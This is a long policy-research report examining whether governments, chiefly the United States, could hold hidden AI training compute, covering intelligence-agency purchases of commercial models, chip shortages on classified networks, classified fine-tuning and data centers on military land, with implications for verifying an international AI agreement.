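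In 1983 the NSA took delivery of a Cray X-MP. The NSA's *Computer Development* (2021), a museum page, describes it as arguably the most powerful computer in the world at the time. The page also calls it the first supercomputer that Cray delivered to a customer, which must mean the first X-MP. But the X-MP, too, was a model that other customers could buy.

The Thinking Machines CM-5 linked hundreds of processors to work on one problem. The NSA paid $25 million for its CM-5 and used it for advanced mathematics. The NSA machine appeared on the first TOP500 list, in June 1993, but first place went to a CM-5 at Los Alamos with twice as many processors.

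NSA's historians disagree about how long the agency led in computing. Sieg writes that its computers were almost always well ahead of those anywhere else. A retired official quoted in the foreword to Burke's history recalled that the agency drove the industry in the early days, kept pace in the 1960s, lost ground in the 1970s and struggled to keep up in the 1980s. The agency's purchases fit the official's account better, at least for general-purpose machines.

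### Public-key cryptography

Britain's signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, had a lead in cryptographic ideas that needed no special computer. With the ciphers of the time, two people had to share a secret key before they could communicate safely. In 1970 James Ellis, a GCHQ engineer, showed that this wasn't necessary in principle. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method. It relies on two large primes being easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the primes can read it.

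American academics knew nothing of this work. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT found a method very similar to Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ had been about six years ahead on the idea and four on the method, but it did not acknowledge its discoveries until December 1997, two decades after the academics had caught up.

GCHQ seems to have gained little from its head start, partly because computers in the 1970s were too slow to make the method convenient. Another lead in ideas lasted longer, about 16 years, and was more useful. In 1974 IBM researchers designing an encryption standard discovered differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by tracking how small changes in a message alter the encrypted version. They strengthened the standard against it and, after discussions with NSA, kept the technique secret. Two Israeli academics,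 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered and published it around 1990.

### How well the analogy fits AI

Codebreaking agencies could get ahead in hardware partly because they paid for machines that nobody else would fund. Several companies turned down codebreaking contracts after the Second World War because they expected little profit, and IBM needed a government customer to build Stretch. NSA describes itself as a "silent partner" of the early computer industry. That relationship was already fading in the 1970s, when Snyder judged that the leading companies could mostly fund their own research. Private buyers now buy most advanced AI chips. An agency could still buy a large cluster, but usually only with hardware that the leading companies already have.

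Codebreaking also benefited from unusual hardware. Burke suggests asking what the computer industry "could not or would not do for NSA", and much of the answer is that companies didn't want to design machines for a single customer. AI accelerators, by contrast, are already specialized machines that companies spend enormous sums improving, so a secret designer would have to build better ones than Nvidia and Google do.

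In the early 1950s, Army engineers built a computer called Abner largely themselves, buying the memory and tape drives from outside companies. It cost about $600,000. No agency could make a modern AI accelerator that way. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading designs, three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A large secret order would leave records at several of these companies. China is a partial exception, because its own factories make accelerators and the state can order them to keep quiet.

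An agreement to limit AI training would, in one respect, make a secret lead easier to keep than it was in the Cold War. NSA's advantages in general-purpose computing faded because commercial machines kept improving. The agreement would hold companies back, so a state that broke the limit might stay ahead for as long as the agreement lasted.

The history of secret ideas is harder to dismiss. If a government laboratory were three years ahead in training methods, about as long as Cocks's lead, each of its chips could do the work of 27 elsewhere, assuming the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite. A 90-day run on El Capitan could then achieve roughly half to all of what Colossus 2 could with public methods, and an inspector could not detect the advantage by counting chips.

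But a three-year lead in AI methods would be harder to get than Cocks's was. Cocks needed only pencil and paper, and he reportedly solved the problem in an evening. AI researchers usually have to test a new method in many training runs, because methods that help small models often fail on large ones. That takes chips and experienced staff, and AI companies have more of both. NSA had trouble recruiting academics even in the Cold War, according to Burke. A secret laboratory could use everything that outsiders publish, but it might still start out behind because companies increasingly keep their best methods to themselves.

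A smaller gain in efficiency is more plausible and could still matter under a strict agreement. If a laboratory cut the computation needed to train a model by two-thirds, it could train that model while staying under a limit meant to prevent this. A rule that counted only FLOP would allow the run, even if inspectors knew about it.

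## Why agencies buy commercial frontier models, and where those models run

American agencies get most of their frontier AI models from companies, and in May 2026 the intelligence agencies were short of chips to run the newest ones. This is strong evidence that they weren't secretly ahead of the industry then. It is weak evidence about later years, because the government's 2027 budget request includes tens of billions of dollars for secure AI data centers, and the Pentagon has discussed letting companies train models on its classified data.

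Buying makes sense because frontier models go out of date within months, and an agency that trained its own would have to keep paying to replace them. Tim Kosiba, NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that the agency wanted "access to all the models" on the market, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. He said NSA had used AI for years, but newer systems were improving so fast that it had to acquire them more aggressively. A White House directive from June told defense and intelligence agencies to get the most capable models to their staff quickly and to avoid relying on one supplier.

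### Company models on government networks

The table lists the main known arrangements in the United States.

| Models | Users | Where they run | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o-series | Nuclear-weapons laboratories | Venado, a classified government machine | Announced August 2025 |
| Anthropic's Claude | Defense Department | Amazon's classified cloud, through Palantir | In dispute since February 2026 |
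| Anthropic's Mythos | NSA | Not public | In experimental use, August 2026 |
| Models from Google, SpaceX and others | Defense Department | Classified networks | Agreements announced May 2026 |
| Commercial models on GenAI.mil | Defense Department staff | Secure servers, unclassified work only | Launched December 2025 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Federal agencies | OpenAI's service for government customers | Available August 2026 |

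Venado is the clearest case, because the laboratories own the machine and could have used it to train their own model. NNSA instead brought in OpenAI's reasoning models to analyze diagnostic data, improve experiment design and help run its facilities. The director of Los Alamos said this was the first time these models had been used for national security work on a government computer of this kind.

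The arrangement also put a company's model on a government machine that outsiders can't inspect. Unlike an agency that only sends questions to a company's servers, the owner of such a machine might be able to retrain the model without the company's help, unless encryption or the contract prevented it.

Some companies adapt their models for classified work before selling them. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models that refuse less often when handling classified material, for national-security customers. Because the company does the training, the agency needs chips only to run the models.

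On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements that let Nvidia, Google, SpaceX and other companies put their AI systems on its classified networks (Setty, *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*, 2026). Claude had previously been one of very few models approved for those networks. The newest models still reach unclassified users first. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July and offered it to federal customers the next month (Defense One, 2026).

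Agencies have usually kept secret documents out of a model's training, even when the model runs on a classified network. They use retrieval-augmented generation instead. Contractors first convert the documents into a searchable index. When an analyst asks a question, the system finds relevant passages that she has clearance to read and gives them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. Many systems then delete the question and the answer. Because this process never changes the model's parameters, it is inference and adds nothing to an agency's training computation.

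Agencies prefer this method because they give each analyst only the secrets her job requires, and a model trained on every document might reveal any of them to anyone (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*). Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, described the dilemma: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." About 14,000 government teams subscribe to Ask Sage, one of the companies that sell such systems.

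### The dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on restricting uses such as mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon cut the company off in February and told its contractors to stop dealing with it, and Anthropic sued in March, according to *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning* (Katz, 2026).

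The government found it hard to stop using the models. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* relays reports that American forces used Claude in their attack on Iran even after President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using it. In April, Axios's sources said that NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had limited to about 40 organizations because of its hacking abilities. Other organizations with access mostly used it to look for weaknesses in their own software.

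By May the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had authorized NSA to keep using Anthropic's technology, and the two sides were finalizing a classified contract. The contract left out the Pentagon's "any lawful use" language and barred the agency from using the model on Americans' data. The White House wanted it as a template for other companies. Intelligence agencies could accept such limits more easily than the Pentagon because the law already restricts their spying on Americans.

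The court cases had mixed results. A California court granted a preliminary injunction that let agencies outside the Pentagon use Claude, and the government appealed. A federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to Punto Informatico's *Nuovi chip AI per la NSA e accordo con Anthropic?*. The dispute was still unresolved in August, but the NSA had exceptions and was testing defenses with versions of Mythos.

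NSA's need for an exception is further evidence that it had no equally good model of its own. But NSA might want Mythos partly to learn what hackers with a similar model could do, and it would have to test Mythos itself for that even if it had a better model. During the Cold War, it also bought standard commercial computers while secretly building special machines. Still, the intelligence agencies struggled to run the commercial models in 2026, which would be odd if one of them had a secret lead.

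### The chip shortage on classified networks

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a reprint of a New York Times article from May 2026, gives the most detailed public account of the shortage. Current and former officials said the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies. That is 15 times what El Capitan cost. Part of the money would pay for data centers that could power and cool Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips.

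The CIA, NSA and other agencies that use classified clouds could not properly test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT, because those versions required Grace Blackwell chips. The agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years for suitable facilities. Mythos ran best on the new chips but could also run on the previous generation, which was one reason for letting NSA keep it. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover NSA, so even with the chips, the agency would have needed a separate agreement to use ChatGPT.

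The administration was also moving $800 million from other purposes to get computing capacity sooner, but neither sum could end the shortage quickly. The agencies run their classified models mainly on Amazon's classified cloud, and Amazon and other providers can't simply reassign a commercial data hall to secret work. The officials therefore expected a significant delay even if Congress approved the money at once. Agencies could do some work on unclassified networks in the meantime, but former officials warned that this might expose secrets.

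This is some of the best available evidence against a large hidden stock of modern chips. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. An agency could probably have tested the newest ChatGPT on a few of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks, whereas a cluster of 10,000 such chips would fill about 140 racks. If NSA had secretly owned that cluster, it could have spared a few racks. The officials might have exaggerated the shortage to get a bigger budget, but the administration took $800 million from other programs, which suggests that it believed them.

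The account has several limits:

- The officials are unnamed. A White House spokesman complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims" and declined to discuss the shortage.
- It concerns classified clouds. El Capitan was already doing secret work at the time, with the equivalent of at least 18,000 H100s, and it didn't relieve the shortage at the CIA or NSA. A tightly restricted program at one agency could likewise have chips that officials elsewhere didn't know about.
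- It concerns the newest chips. An agency could have had thousands of H100s and still been unable to run software that OpenAI had prepared for Grace Blackwell.
- It describes only the United States in May 2026, and the government's response to the shortage was to buy more chips.

The evidence is therefore strongest against the existence of a secret cluster of Blackwell chips shared among the intelligence agencies. It is much weaker against an older or isolated cluster of a few thousand chips, which could still violate a strict agreement.

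### Whether Congress approved the money

No public document confirms that Congress had approved the $9 billion by mid-November 2026. The final decision may never become public, because Congress keeps the details of intelligence spending secret.

An authorization act sets out what agencies may do and how much they may spend, and an appropriations act provides the money. Intelligence committees in both chambers have approved authorization bills for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Vance (2026), in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*, reports that the House bill gives priority to AI. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) puts the amounts in a classified annex. Its public part has eleven sections on AI, on topics such as targeting and security research,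 but none shows whether the agencies would get their chips.

Most intelligence money comes through the defense appropriations act, which was also unfinished. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *A Bill Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft on November 15. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* appeared alongside news that Congress had not settled the overall totals and that the White House was preparing for another stopgap bill. Stopgap bills normally fund existing programs but not new ones, so a large chip purchase would usually have to wait or get a special exception.

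*DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), an April notice from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), puts the request for the main civilian and military intelligence budget at $81.9 billion. ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* gives the same figure for the previous year's request. If the new request included $9 billion for chips, other programs would have had to shrink, so the chip request was probably added later or belonged to another budget.

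That other budget might be the Military Intelligence Program, which pays for intelligence that supports military operations. The request for fiscal 2027 was $50 billion, up from a total of $31 billion the year before. The $19 billion increase could easily cover the chips, but it could also pay for satellites, aircraft or anything else the armed forces use to collect intelligence.

### Testing models at NSA

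NSA also needs company models because it has to test them. A June 2, 2026, executive order directs NSA, the Treasury and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of advanced AI. Budd (2026), a senator's letter to the White House, describes the order and raises reports that officials told another government testing center to stop publishing its findings. If those reports are right, the public will learn less about government tests as NSA takes on more of them.

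Under the voluntary process, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. NSA might use a company's own service or install the model on a government system. Kosiba did not disclose whether any company had yet taken part. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a bill two House members introduced on November 10 would make the reviews mandatory and give NSA information about how developers trained their models.

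The public budget doesn't show how much NSA spends on testing. If the agency spent billions of dollars a year on it, that would be several percent of the whole $78.1 billion appropriation for fiscal 2026, enough to buy or rent a large amount of computing. Most of that computing would go to inference, because a hacking test has a model attempt the same tasks many times. Testers also sometimes fine-tune a model so that it stops refusing requests, which takes little computation but is a form of training.

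Testing would give NSA a legitimate reason to keep both frontier models and many accelerators at a secure site. An inspector who found both would need to see records of the jobs run there to know whether the agency had only tested the models or also improved them.

### Training on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a defense official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data in secure facilities, a change from its practice of keeping such data out of training. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and only company employees with security clearances would be able to see it. Officials planned to try the models on unclassified data first.

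The Decoder called this the first time that material such as surveillance reports would become part of a model. The weapons laboratories had already trained language models on their own secret networks, so the new element is combining intelligence data with a leading company's model.

This is a form of fine-tuning, and the computation it requires depends mostly on the amount of data. The table applies the earlier rule of six operations per parameter per token to a hypothetical model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token. The last column assumes 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization.

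| Classified data | Training FLOP | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 1.2×10²¹ | 5 minutes |
| 100 billion tokens | 1.2×10²³ | 8 hours |
| 10 trillion tokens | 1.2×10²⁵ | 35 days |

A billion tokens is a large library of reports, and training on it would fall below every numerical limit discussed so far. Training on a hundred billion tokens would slightly exceed the post-training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Training on ten trillion would exceed the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, but only an agency with huge quantities of intercepted messages and transcribed calls might have that much text. Much of that material would be repetitive and of little use for training, so training on ten trillion tokens is unlikely.

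Reinforcement learning could grow further because it doesn't need a large collection of documents. A model could practice breaking into simulated networks for as long as the agency was willing to pay. The results might justify the cost, since companies are unlikely to have realistic copies of foreign military systems to practice on. An agency would also have to repeat its training whenever it adopted a new base model, which could be several times a year.

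The need to keep secrets separate is a reason not to train one very large model. An agency that wanted to keep its Iraq and China files apart might train a separate version for each group of analysts. That would multiply the number of training runs but keep each one small. A Verifier would have to decide whether to count the runs separately or add them up.

Secrecy would be imperfect because company engineers would know roughly how long the training took and how many chips it used, and any participating company would have its own records of the base model. But people with clearances face prosecution if they disclose secrets, so inspectors couldn't count on hearing from them unless an agreement protected such reports.

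### Classified clouds and government-owned data centers

Commercial providers are adding capacity for this work. Amazon's plan for up to 1.3 GW of government capacity is the largest with a published size. In July 2026 CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to the biggest AI companies, announced it would install its platform in data centers that meet the standard for the most sensitive intelligence. Leidos, a defense contractor, will get the facilities accredited, design their security and connect them to the agencies' systems (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*).

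Constantin writes that clearance, not chips, limits such projects. This is compatible with the account of a chip shortage if the main shortage is of chips in accredited buildings. A provider that can get commercial chips still needs a secure hall, cleared staff and government approval before it can use them for secret work. A partnership like this one could shorten that process.

AI companies both train and run models on CoreWeave's clusters, so a classified version with the same fast networks could do either job. The number of chips and the sites are not public.

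The Pentagon also wants to own much more of its computing. Its fiscal 2027 budget requests $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The Pentagon would use the money to replace scattered groups of GPUs with secure data centers at several sites, equipped with GPUs and AI supercomputers. The request is almost 50 times El Capitan's cost, though much of the money would go on buildings and power. MeriTalk reports $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, which may include the AI Arsenal.

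These figures are requests, and they seem unlikely to pass in full. Much of the money depends on a separate $350 billion bill that would use reconciliation, a special budget procedure. House appropriators called that approach "risky and uncoordinated," according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. In November the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations panel said Congress had run out of time for reconciliation. Even approved money can be slow to arrive. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had committed only half the funds from the previous reconciliation act almost a year after it passed.

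If the Pentagon builds the AI Arsenal, it will probably run commercial models there, since it is already adding commercial AI to battle planning and supply management. But with a fast enough network, it could also use the chips for training whenever demand for those models was low. If the Pentagon bought the chips outright, no cloud company would have independent records of who used them, although Nvidia or AMD would still know how many it had sold.

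Cost may push agencies in the same direction. Sterling Thomas, chief scientist at the Government Accountability Office, said in November that many discounted AI contracts were expiring and that the full prices would slow federal use of AI. ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire* reports his suggestion that agencies could save money by running freely downloadable models on their own hardware. He was talking about federal agencies in general, but an intelligence agency that followed the advice would have its own chips and copy of a model, and could retrain it without a company's permission.

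### Other countries

Several other governments also depend on companies' models. Britain's counterparts to the NSA say they have access to Mythos through the country's AI Security Institute, according to Katz. Chinese military units ask for DeepSeek in their tenders. France's defense ministry has an agreement with Mistral, and France, unlike Britain, has also bought a classified machine, Asgard, that can train models on French secrets.

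Israel may rely more than the United States on systems it builds itself. Ynet's *Not tanks or jets*, a commentary on the $9 billion request, contrasts American purchases with the Israeli army's preference for developing systems internally. Its main example is Lohem, a planning system that the army used for recent strikes without depending entirely on civilian clouds. Planning software isn't a frontier model, so Lohem is weak evidence of how much AI training Israel does. A language model would be a closer parallel, and journalists reported in 2025 that Israel's signals-intelligence unit was developing one from intercepted Arabic conversations. The unit has not disclosed how much computation it used.

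## Commercial AI data centers on Energy Department and military land

The American government has also started offering land at its secure sites to companies that want to build AI data centers. Some of these projects would be much larger than the weapons laboratories' machines. At the average efficiency of OpenAI's fleet in 2025, the first 100 MW planned for Fort Bliss, an Army base in Texas, would support about 90,000 H100e, twice the upper estimate for El Capitan. The full project would be thirty times larger. Outsiders will probably be able to estimate the size of these sites almost as well as that of other commercial data centers. Finding out who uses the chips could be harder, and a government that wanted to keep inspectors out could cite the need to protect secrets at the surrounding base.

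### How the land became available

In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to find sites that companies could lease for large AI data centers. In July President Trump replaced that order with Executive Order 14318, which speeds up federal permits for data centers and directs the Pentagon to lease suitable land on its bases. A day later the Energy Department chose four sites from a list of 16: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah uranium plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

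Paducah and Savannah River now have developers, but Oak Ridge doesn't. Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, reported in August 2026 that the department wasn't accepting the proposals it had requested and had turned its attention to Kentucky and Ohio. The Ohio site, Portsmouth, is another closed uranium plant and wasn't among the original four. None of the sources cited here reports on progress in Idaho.

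The armed forces use a law that lets them lease out land they don't need now but want to keep. In October 2025, the Air Force offered land at five bases in Arizona, California, Georgia, New Jersey and Tennessee. It later added about 4,700 acres at three bases in Alaska, according to *Air Force Seeks Industry Partners for AI Data Center Development in Alaska* (Jamison, 2026).

The Army's first offer covered Fort Bliss and Fort Hood in Texas, Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The developer would finance, build, own and run the data center, according to a copy of the notice on SAM Daily (2026). DefenseScoop reported that the leases would last 50 years and that the Army wanted to earn as much as possible from them.

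These first offers had mixed results. National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* explains that developers could find comparable private land without federal lease restrictions, environmental reviews or base security. Private land has since become harder to use because many communities now oppose data centers. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports an August 2026 poll in which about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area.

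The Army made a new offer covering nine bases on November 19, 2026, with proposals due by January 18, 2027. This time every project must include a power plant, and the data center is optional. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* helps explain the change. It evaluated 12 military and 17 Energy Department sites and found that nearly all lacked the generating capacity for a gigawatt-scale data center. At that scale, the energy infrastructure would cost about as much as the data center.

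### Projects and their progress

The table includes the Stratos project in Utah, which is on private land but is backed by a state military development agency. Dashes mark missing information.

| Site | Landlord | Developer | Planned power | Stage | Date of report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky | Energy Department | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 GW | Developer chosen, completion due in 2031 | July 2026 |
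| Savannah River, South Carolina | NNSA | Amentum | 2 GW of generation | Lease negotiations | July 2026 |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Energy Department | — | — | Announced | March 2026 |
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Army | Carlyle | 100 MW, then 3 GW | Conditional selection, still planned in October | October 2026 |
| Dugway, Utah | Army | CyrusOne | — | Conditional selection | March 2026 |
| Stratos, Utah | Private land under a state agency's control | O'Leary Digital | 1.5 GW, then up to 9 GW of generation | Engineering and environmental studies | Autumn 2026 |

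These reports describe agreements, negotiations and studies, but no finished buildings. The plan for Paducah is the most detailed. The Associated Press' *Energy Department to Turn Kentucky Uranium Plant into Data Center* (2026) puts its cost at $100 billion, with Brookfield expecting about 70 percent of that to go to computing equipment. At Savannah River, NNSA has only chosen a company to negotiate a lease with, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

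The Army's schedule looks optimistic. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (March 2026) projects that Fort Bliss will start operating in fiscal 2027 and Dugway in fiscal 2029. Officials want Fort Bliss to reach 3 GW by 2029, slightly more than the total generating capacity of the local utility, El Paso Electric. The smaller Paducah project has two more years to finish. The Army also can't sign a lease until it completes an environmental review.

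If Paducah, Savannah River and Fort Bliss all reached their planned size, together they would have 6.8 GW, enough for about 6 million H100e at the 2025 efficiency. That is more than a third of the capacity Epoch AI counted at the world's 96 largest tracked sites in November 2026. Some projects will probably shrink or fail, but even one could change how much AI computing is on secure government land.

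### Utah's military development authority and the Stratos project

Utah's legislature created the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA) in 2007 to strengthen the state's ties with the armed forces. The authority has built a business park beside Hill Air Force Base and an addition to a ski resort that caters to military families. The NSA used MIDA to arrange utilities for the Utah Data Center, and a 2013 state law let MIDA tax the center's electricity.

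Stratos is a proposed data center in Hansel Valley, a remote part of Box Elder County. Its best-known backer is the television investor Kevin O'Leary. MIDA controls the land, approved the project in May 2026 and would collect taxes from it. FOX 13's *Here are the ties between the Stratos data center and the U.S* reports that some of the tax money would pay for Utah National Guard buildings. A MIDA board member told the station that many of the Guard's construction projects would be classified, but he was not describing the data center.

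The backers hope the military or defense contractors will become customers alongside AI companies. MIDA has encouraged the idea. Jerry Stevenson, another board member, said the armed forces were "very interested in data centers here in Utah", according to KPCW's *MIDA moves cautiously as governor calls for reform* (2026). But no military contract has been announced and the site isn't next to a base, so for now Stratos is a commercial project.

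The Stratos data center hasn't been very secret either. *County commissioners had two meetings about Stratos data center* (Carlisle, 2026) reports that the meetings took place before the public heard of the project, but the plans came out that spring and three lawsuits followed. KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead* reports that the developer will publish its water withdrawals every year under a new state law.

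Those water figures would be a poor guide to the site's computing capacity. The developer expects the completed site to use less than 900,000 gallons a day, which would suggest roughly 100 MW by the evaporation estimate used for the Utah Data Center. Stratos could have dozens of times that much power if it mostly uses cooling systems that recycle their water.

Utah might soon restrict MIDA. The governor wants major reform, and one state representative is drafting a bill to limit MIDA to land within five miles of a military installation. KSL's *Cox calls for 'major reform' to MIDA after data center pushback* reports that data centers would qualify as MIDA projects only if the federal government owned all the land and buildings. The bill would stop MIDA from sponsoring another project like Stratos, but it would still allow the government's own secret sites.

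### Ownership and entry

On leased bases, the government owns the land and the company owns the buildings. This helps a Verifier because a private owner's lenders, insurers, suppliers and customers know what it has bought. Paducah alone would involve about $70 billion of equipment. It would need about 8,000 construction workers and 600 permanent staff, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Few of the construction workers would need security clearances if the site did only commercial work.

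According to Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026), developers on the nine bases must be mostly American-owned, and the Army must approve any change of owner. The Army will generally reject financing that limits its right to end the lease. These terms give it leverage over developers, though ending a lease wouldn't by itself give the Army the chips.

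Who controls entry to a data center on a base depends on where the base fence runs. The Department of the Air Force promises in its *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* to "move the fence" if it can, so that workers can reach the data center without passing through the base. If it can't, they will have to meet the base's security requirements. For inspectors, a visit through a separate entrance on a public road would be much like a visit to any commercial data center, but inside the main fence the base commander would also have a say.

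### Whether the government gets the computing

A lease doesn't automatically give the government any chips. The Air Force expects its data centers to serve mainly commercial customers and doesn't promise to use them. An Air Force unit that wanted computing time would negotiate a separate contract. The Army's November offer likewise requires developers to find their own customers for power and computing.

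The Army has described its earlier projects at Fort Bliss and Dugway differently. Nieberg (2026), in *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*, reports that developers there would get land in exchange for giving the Army access to computing power, though the final leases will have to settle what the Army gets. She also quotes the Army secretary calling Fort Bliss "the first hyper-scale data center that the Pentagon has ever done".

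One possibility is that a company pays part of its rent in computing. The law allows payment in services as well as money, and the Army prefers it. But rent would buy little at this scale. Suppose a developer owed $10 million a year and an hour on an H100 cost $2:

*$10 million ÷ ($2 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 570 H100s running all year*

That would be well over the 16-H100e limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, but less than 1 percent of the first phase at Fort Bliss. The government would have to buy a much larger share separately, and the Pentagon could just as well buy it from a data center on private land. The Defense Production Act would also apply at either kind of site.

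### Permits and power records

Fort Bliss is close to two private projects, which makes a useful comparison. Meta is building a data center in El Paso, and Oracle is building one called Project Jupiter about 20 miles away in New Mexico. ProPublica's *New Mexico and El Paso Spent Millions on Climate Plans* gives emissions for both, based on public permits and utility filings. Project Jupiter's air permit would allow its power plant to emit up to 8.8 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. An efficient gas-fueled plant emits about 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour, so an analyst with only the permit could estimate the plant's size:

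*8.8 million tons ÷ (0.4 tons × 8,760 hours) ≈ 2,500 MW*

The supplier gives 2.45 GW, so the estimate is very close.

No similar calculation is possible yet for Fort Bliss because the Army has released too little information. El Paso Electric doesn't know whether the data center will connect to its grid. The Army hadn't formally requested service by spring 2026, and the utility referred questions back to the base, according to WTOP's *Proposed Fort Bliss data center could use more power* (2026). Some of this silence may reflect how early the project is, since the Army is still negotiating, while Meta and Oracle have started building.

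A data center's source of electricity may affect how much the public can learn about it more than whether it sits on government land. At Paducah, state regulators must approve the power agreement, which should leave a public record even though the Energy Department owns the site. A data center with its own power plant avoids much of that scrutiny wherever it is. The Army's first offer required at least 100 MW of on-site generation, according to the consultancy Strategic Partnerships, so Army projects will often lack a utility's records.

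A gas plant on a base would still normally need an air permit, and the lease requires a federal environmental review. But National Law Review notes that only federal law applies on some of the nine bases, which could limit what state and local regulators can demand. The president can also exempt federal facilities from some pollution rules. Since the 1990s, presidents have used such an exemption to keep hazardous-waste information about the Air Force's secret site at Groom Lake, Nevada, out of public records. An exemption would be harder to justify for a company's power plant that mostly served commercial customers.

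### How a commercial hall could become classified

The Army is openly looking for classified data centers. Its November offer gives first preference to hardened, isolated campuses built to the intelligence agencies' standard for Top Secret work, and second preference to ordinary AI and supercomputing facilities. The Army won't promise to rent the secure space, so developers would build it only if they expected intelligence agencies, the armed forces or their contractors to rent it.

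A hall built to that standard could start with commercial customers and take classified ones later. Outsiders might notice nothing, because the building, the chips and the power supply would stay the same. The owner and the customers who had to leave would know about the change, but those who stayed or took over the work would have to keep it secret.

Converting an ordinary hall would be slower. The standard covers security during construction as well as walls, doors and alarms, so officials may not accept a building that uncleared workers built with unvetted materials. A base already has guards and a perimeter, which would save some of this work, but a provider could also convert a hall on private land, as CoreWeave and Leidos plan to do.

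### Whether the host's exemptions would apply

The best argument that these sites are as visible as other large data centers is that anything this large is hard to hide. A gigawatt campus needs turbines or transmission lines, thousands of workers and years of construction. Satellites can photograph a fenced site, though military airspace can keep out drones. The companies also have reason to announce their projects, because they need customers and investors. On this view, a Verifier could add Fort Bliss to its list of known sites long before the first chip arrived.

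The opposing argument is that the Verifier might find the site but be unable to inspect it. If an agreement exempted "military installations" or "nuclear-weapons sites", the exemption could cover the data centers at Fort Bliss and Savannah River even if all their customers were private companies. The government might also have a real reason to refuse entry, since Savannah River still handles tritium for nuclear warheads and Dugway tests defenses against chemical and biological weapons. Scher and Thiergart advise keeping AI data centers off such sites, but current American policy is to put them there.

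Both arguments can be right, because one is about how much computing there is and the other is about how it is used. Leased sites would probably add few data centers that nobody knows about, but they could greatly increase the number whose owners can refuse to account for their work.

Other countries would gain less from an exemption based on land. In 2025, Britain chose Culham, the headquarters of its civilian atomic energy authority, as its first special zone for AI data centers, but Culham does fusion research rather than weapons work. In 2016, China ordered its armed forces to stop selling services to the public, including renting out property, so it is unlikely to copy the American leases directly. Chinese negotiators might therefore object to a rule that let the United States exempt commercial data centers on its bases, or ask for a matching exemption for state computing centers with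 military users.

Negotiators could avoid this by basing the exemption on the work a data center does rather than the land it occupies. A commercial data center on a base would then have to be declared and inspected like any other until it took on classified work, and the owner would have to report that change. The United States could make such a rule easier to accept by giving each leased site its own entrance, as the Air Force already hopes to do.

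## Estimating classified AI compute from chips, budgets and power

Nobody outside government can count the chips used for classified AI work, but public records of chip sales, intelligence spending and electricity use limit how many there could be. For the United States, spending gives the tightest limit. It suggests that secure government sites and classified clouds together held between about 20,000 and 370,000 H100e in late 2026, probably nearer 100,000. For China, chip counts give the best limit, but the armed forces and security agencies could still have anywhere from about 1,000 to 450,000 H100e.

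### Chips with no named owner

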